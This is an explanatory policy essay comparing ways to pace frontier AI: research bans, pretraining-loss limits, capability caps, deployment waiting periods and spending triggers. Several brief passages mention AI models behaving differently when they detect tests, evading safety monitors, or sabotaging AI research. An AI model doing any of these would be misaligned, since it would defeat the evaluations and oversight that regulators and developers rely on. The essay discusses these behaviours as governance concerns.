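Some efficiency research needs so little compute that a compute cap would hardly affect it. In 2025 Aaron Scher, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would restrict such research directly. Besides banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring clusters of more than sixteen H100s, the agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research that greatly reduces the compute needed for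 training could have both effects.

The case for restricting research rests on Barnett's point that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government dismantles a data centre, researchers will still know the methods that have been published.

The earlier example of a small group with the budget for sixteen H100s shows how much a research limit could achieve. Suppose a limit halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so a threefold yearly gain becomes 1.7-fold and a tenfold gain becomes 3.2-fold. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today:

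| Years until the group's budget is enough | 3-fold a year before the limit | 10-fold a year before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving, no research limit | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Chips stop improving, no research limit | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Chips keep improving, with a research limit | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Chips stop improving, with a research limit | 11.3 | 5.4 |

On these assumptions, a research limit delays the group more than a freeze in chip design does. The limit also matters most during a stall, when better algorithms are the main way left to reduce the cost of training. But the 50% reduction is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that a ban could achieve it.

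Verification is the main difficulty. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied needed almost no compute, so inspectors could watch every large cluster and still miss the work behind them. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that, besides tracking chips, inspectors interview researchers and governments protect whistleblowers. Interviews and whistleblowing depend on people knowing about the prohibited work, and fewer people will know as AI agents do more of it.

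The ban's scope would also be hard to define. DeepSeek's compressed attention makes long documents cheaper for customers to process, and its low-precision arithmetic reduces the memory needed to serve a model. Similar techniques make training cheaper. If a regulator permitted research on serving models but prohibited research on training them, many of the permitted results would still apply to training.

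A ban would also interfere with scientific freedom. Anyone who can rent eight H100s can enter the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to make training faster. Banning such contests, or the publication of their results, would restrict ordinary open science because of what others might do with it. In the United States, such a ban would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

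A ban on efficiency research could sacrifice large benefits. In an earlier example, better methods cut the cost of a $50,000 task to between $1,100 and $4,400 in two years, while chip rental prices stayed the same. A complete halt would leave the cost near $50,000. Companies that already had strong models and many chips would lose less than the universities and small firms that depend on falling costs. A government would need to be fairly confident that the danger was serious before accepting these losses, especially as it couldn't be sure that everyone else was obeying the ban.

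### Limiting pretraining loss

Pachocki would instead have developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements of their models. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

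Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's log-perplexity has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76, the score of one of OpenAI's recent models, to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 a month or two later. At the slower pace of 2022 to 2025, reaching that range would take roughly three to four years.

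A big advantage of a limit on loss over a compute threshold is that it would still work in a hardware stall, even if all further improvement in pretraining came from better algorithms. If a developer found a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the loss limit would still apply even though a compute threshold might not.

Measuring a base model's loss takes little compute once an auditor has the model. Running a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro over ten million tokens of test text would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly one H100-hour at 30% of peak speed. The auditor would need text that the model had not trained on, and a common unit for comparing loss across models.

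The unit of loss matters because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are then 0.76 and 0.58. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would be stricter for Anthropic. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard.

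Companies might also inflate their models' loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues want them to inspect the training methods and data. Auditors could also train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

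### Equal loss, unequal capability

A more basic problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which Kaplan counts against using it as a limit. Faisal reports Kaplan's examples, which use an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
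| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three losses are between 0.902 and 0.904. On Epoch AI's version of the index, the frontier has risen by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year of progress. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

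Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic also objects, Lorica notes, that laboratories could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train.

Ivanov found that about half of the progress in open models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) came without lower loss. A loss limit would not affect that part. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit could cut the pace of progress by about half at most.

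Ivanov treats that condition as uncertain because the models all came from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a loss limit, developers would probably put more effort into post-training, which might speed up progress at fixed loss. Progress might also slow down if further post-training gains need better base models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

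A hardware stall would strengthen a loss limit somewhat, because reinforcement learning and generating long answers also take compute. But developers could shift chips to those uses once they no longer needed them for pretraining. A stall and a loss limit together would slow AI more than either alone, though Ivanov's data can't show by how much.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when the limit ends. If researchers keep improving algorithms threefold a year, a two-year limit leaves them with methods nine times as efficient that nobody has yet used at full scale. If the yearly gain is tenfold, the methods are 100 times as efficient. If the compute available for training also kept growing fivefold a year, the first run after the limit could use 25 times as much compute. A company that broke the agreement could make the same jump, and so could anyone who stole the methods and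 had enough chips. A hardware stall would prevent the 25-fold growth in compute but not the gains from better algorithms.

For this reason, Larsen and colleagues would prefer to also restrict research on pretraining methods. They still support the loss limit on its own, because a delay has value even if faster progress follows, and developers could add further limits later. Their position seems right as long as companies don't treat the loss limit as a substitute for rules on post-training.

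### Measuring the finished model

According to Faisal, evaluators would measure three things under Kaplan's alternative: a model's capability after post-training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use.

Lifland and colleagues describe a similar cap based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private benchmarks so that developers can't train for the test. A capability score covers gains from distillation, reinforcement learning and better data, however little compute they took, so it would remain useful if hardware progress stalled.

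One weakness of a capability cap is that the score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. AISI found that some models kept improving when it allowed them more than 100 million tokens, so a model could score below the cap with a small inference budget and above it with a large one. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Pachocki expects them to get better at detecting tests. Nobody can run the tests until the model exists, so a company may learn only after training that it has exceeded the cap.

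A different approach is to control how companies use their newest models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer wait, perhaps nine months. The rule would weaken the feedback loop in which AI helps build its successors and leave more time to check whether a model might sabotage the research.

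The rule would have less effect in a stall. At 16.6 points of progress a year, a model nine months behind the frontier scores about 12 points below it. If progress halved, the gap would be about 6 points, and companies would lose less by using the older model.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on research compute as similarly good or slightly better than these waiting periods. Setting political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period has more lasting structural benefits.

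### Other triggers

A regulator could keep a compute threshold but apply it to effective compute, which accounts for gains in algorithmic efficiency. This would work well if anyone could measure those gains reliably, but Epoch AI's 80% interval for yearly gains runs from twofold to 50-fold. After three years of adjustment, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would fall to 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of that interval and 8×10¹⁹ FLOP at the high end. A single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could perform 8×10¹⁹ FLOP in about three days.

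Companies could provide better figures by retraining small models with old and new methods. But if the gains grow with scale, a small test would understate how much a method saves in a large run. Companies would also have a reason to choose tests that made their methods look less efficient.

Duties could instead apply to the company as a whole. California already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but only if they have also trained a model above the compute threshold. A law without the compute condition could cover everything a large developer does, including research, distillation and models it never releases.

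Spending on research compute might be a better trigger than revenue, because a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. On the disclosed or estimated figures, a trigger of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but not Z.ai or MiniMax a year later. A trigger of $100 million would have covered all three. Accountants could check this spending without measuring a company's algorithms.

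Better algorithms would still let a follower reach a given capability on a smaller budget. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, research and training that cost $1 billion would cost about $110 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A company-based rule therefore covers the leaders well, since they tend to spend whatever they can raise, but does little about small groups that copy them. A company might also split its work among several firms to stay below the trigger, so the law would have to treat related firms as one.

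Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It does not define these systems by compute or spending, so more efficient training would not exempt a system. But courts and developers would need to know exactly which systems have the traits, and Reason objects in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

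### Whether to slow AI at all

Many of these rules would deliberately slow AI, and some people who take its risks seriously reject that aim or doubt that governments can achieve it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can make it safely. But he supports slower, more controlled progress, and in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

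The concern about rivals is serious for the 15% cap. Parrack considered a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. If both used the same share of their compute for research and only the American laboratory then cut its research compute 4.4-fold, it would have about 20% less than its rival. Slower American progress would also leave the Chinese laboratory with weaker models to distil, but with more research compute than its rival, the Chinese laboratory might need them less.

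Lifland replies that the United States doesn't have a long enough lead to make AI safe by slowing down alone. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how dangerous the next few years are. Someone who expects AI to be fairly easy to control has much less reason to delay its medical and economic benefits, even by a year.

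Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that "pacing" has no agreed meaning, so supporters and opponents often argue about different policies. He thinks pausing and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. But he expects governments to try some form of pacing anyway, and fears they will choose a bad one if nobody has worked out a better one beforehand. The Effective Altruism Forum post likewise describes significant downsides to taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training, and recommends limits on research compute only if a slowdown becomes necessary.

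A hardware stall would slow AI even without new rules, so the benefit of a further slowdown might be smaller. It would also make mistakes harder to reverse, because a country that had fallen behind could not catch up quickly by buying better chips.

### Which rules still need to know where the chips are

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs audited compute accounts, even if it never mentions compute. Without them, a company could obey the limit on the chips that auditors can see and break it on others. For example, auditors can't confirm that a company has stopped using its newest model for research unless they know about all the chips that could be running it.

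The argument applies most strongly to caps on research compute, since an undeclared cluster adds directly to what a company can do. It also applies to limits on loss and capability, because an auditor can test any model the company hands over, but only a search for the chips could reveal a model it hides.

Much efficiency research needs few chips, so a ban on it would depend less on finding chips, and finding them wouldn't be enough to enforce it. Company-based duties depend least on finding chips. A regulator can identify the largest developers from their financial accounts and require them to report on their research, although it would need access to their computing records to check the reports.

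The tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. If countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so countries would give up much less by joining an agreement.
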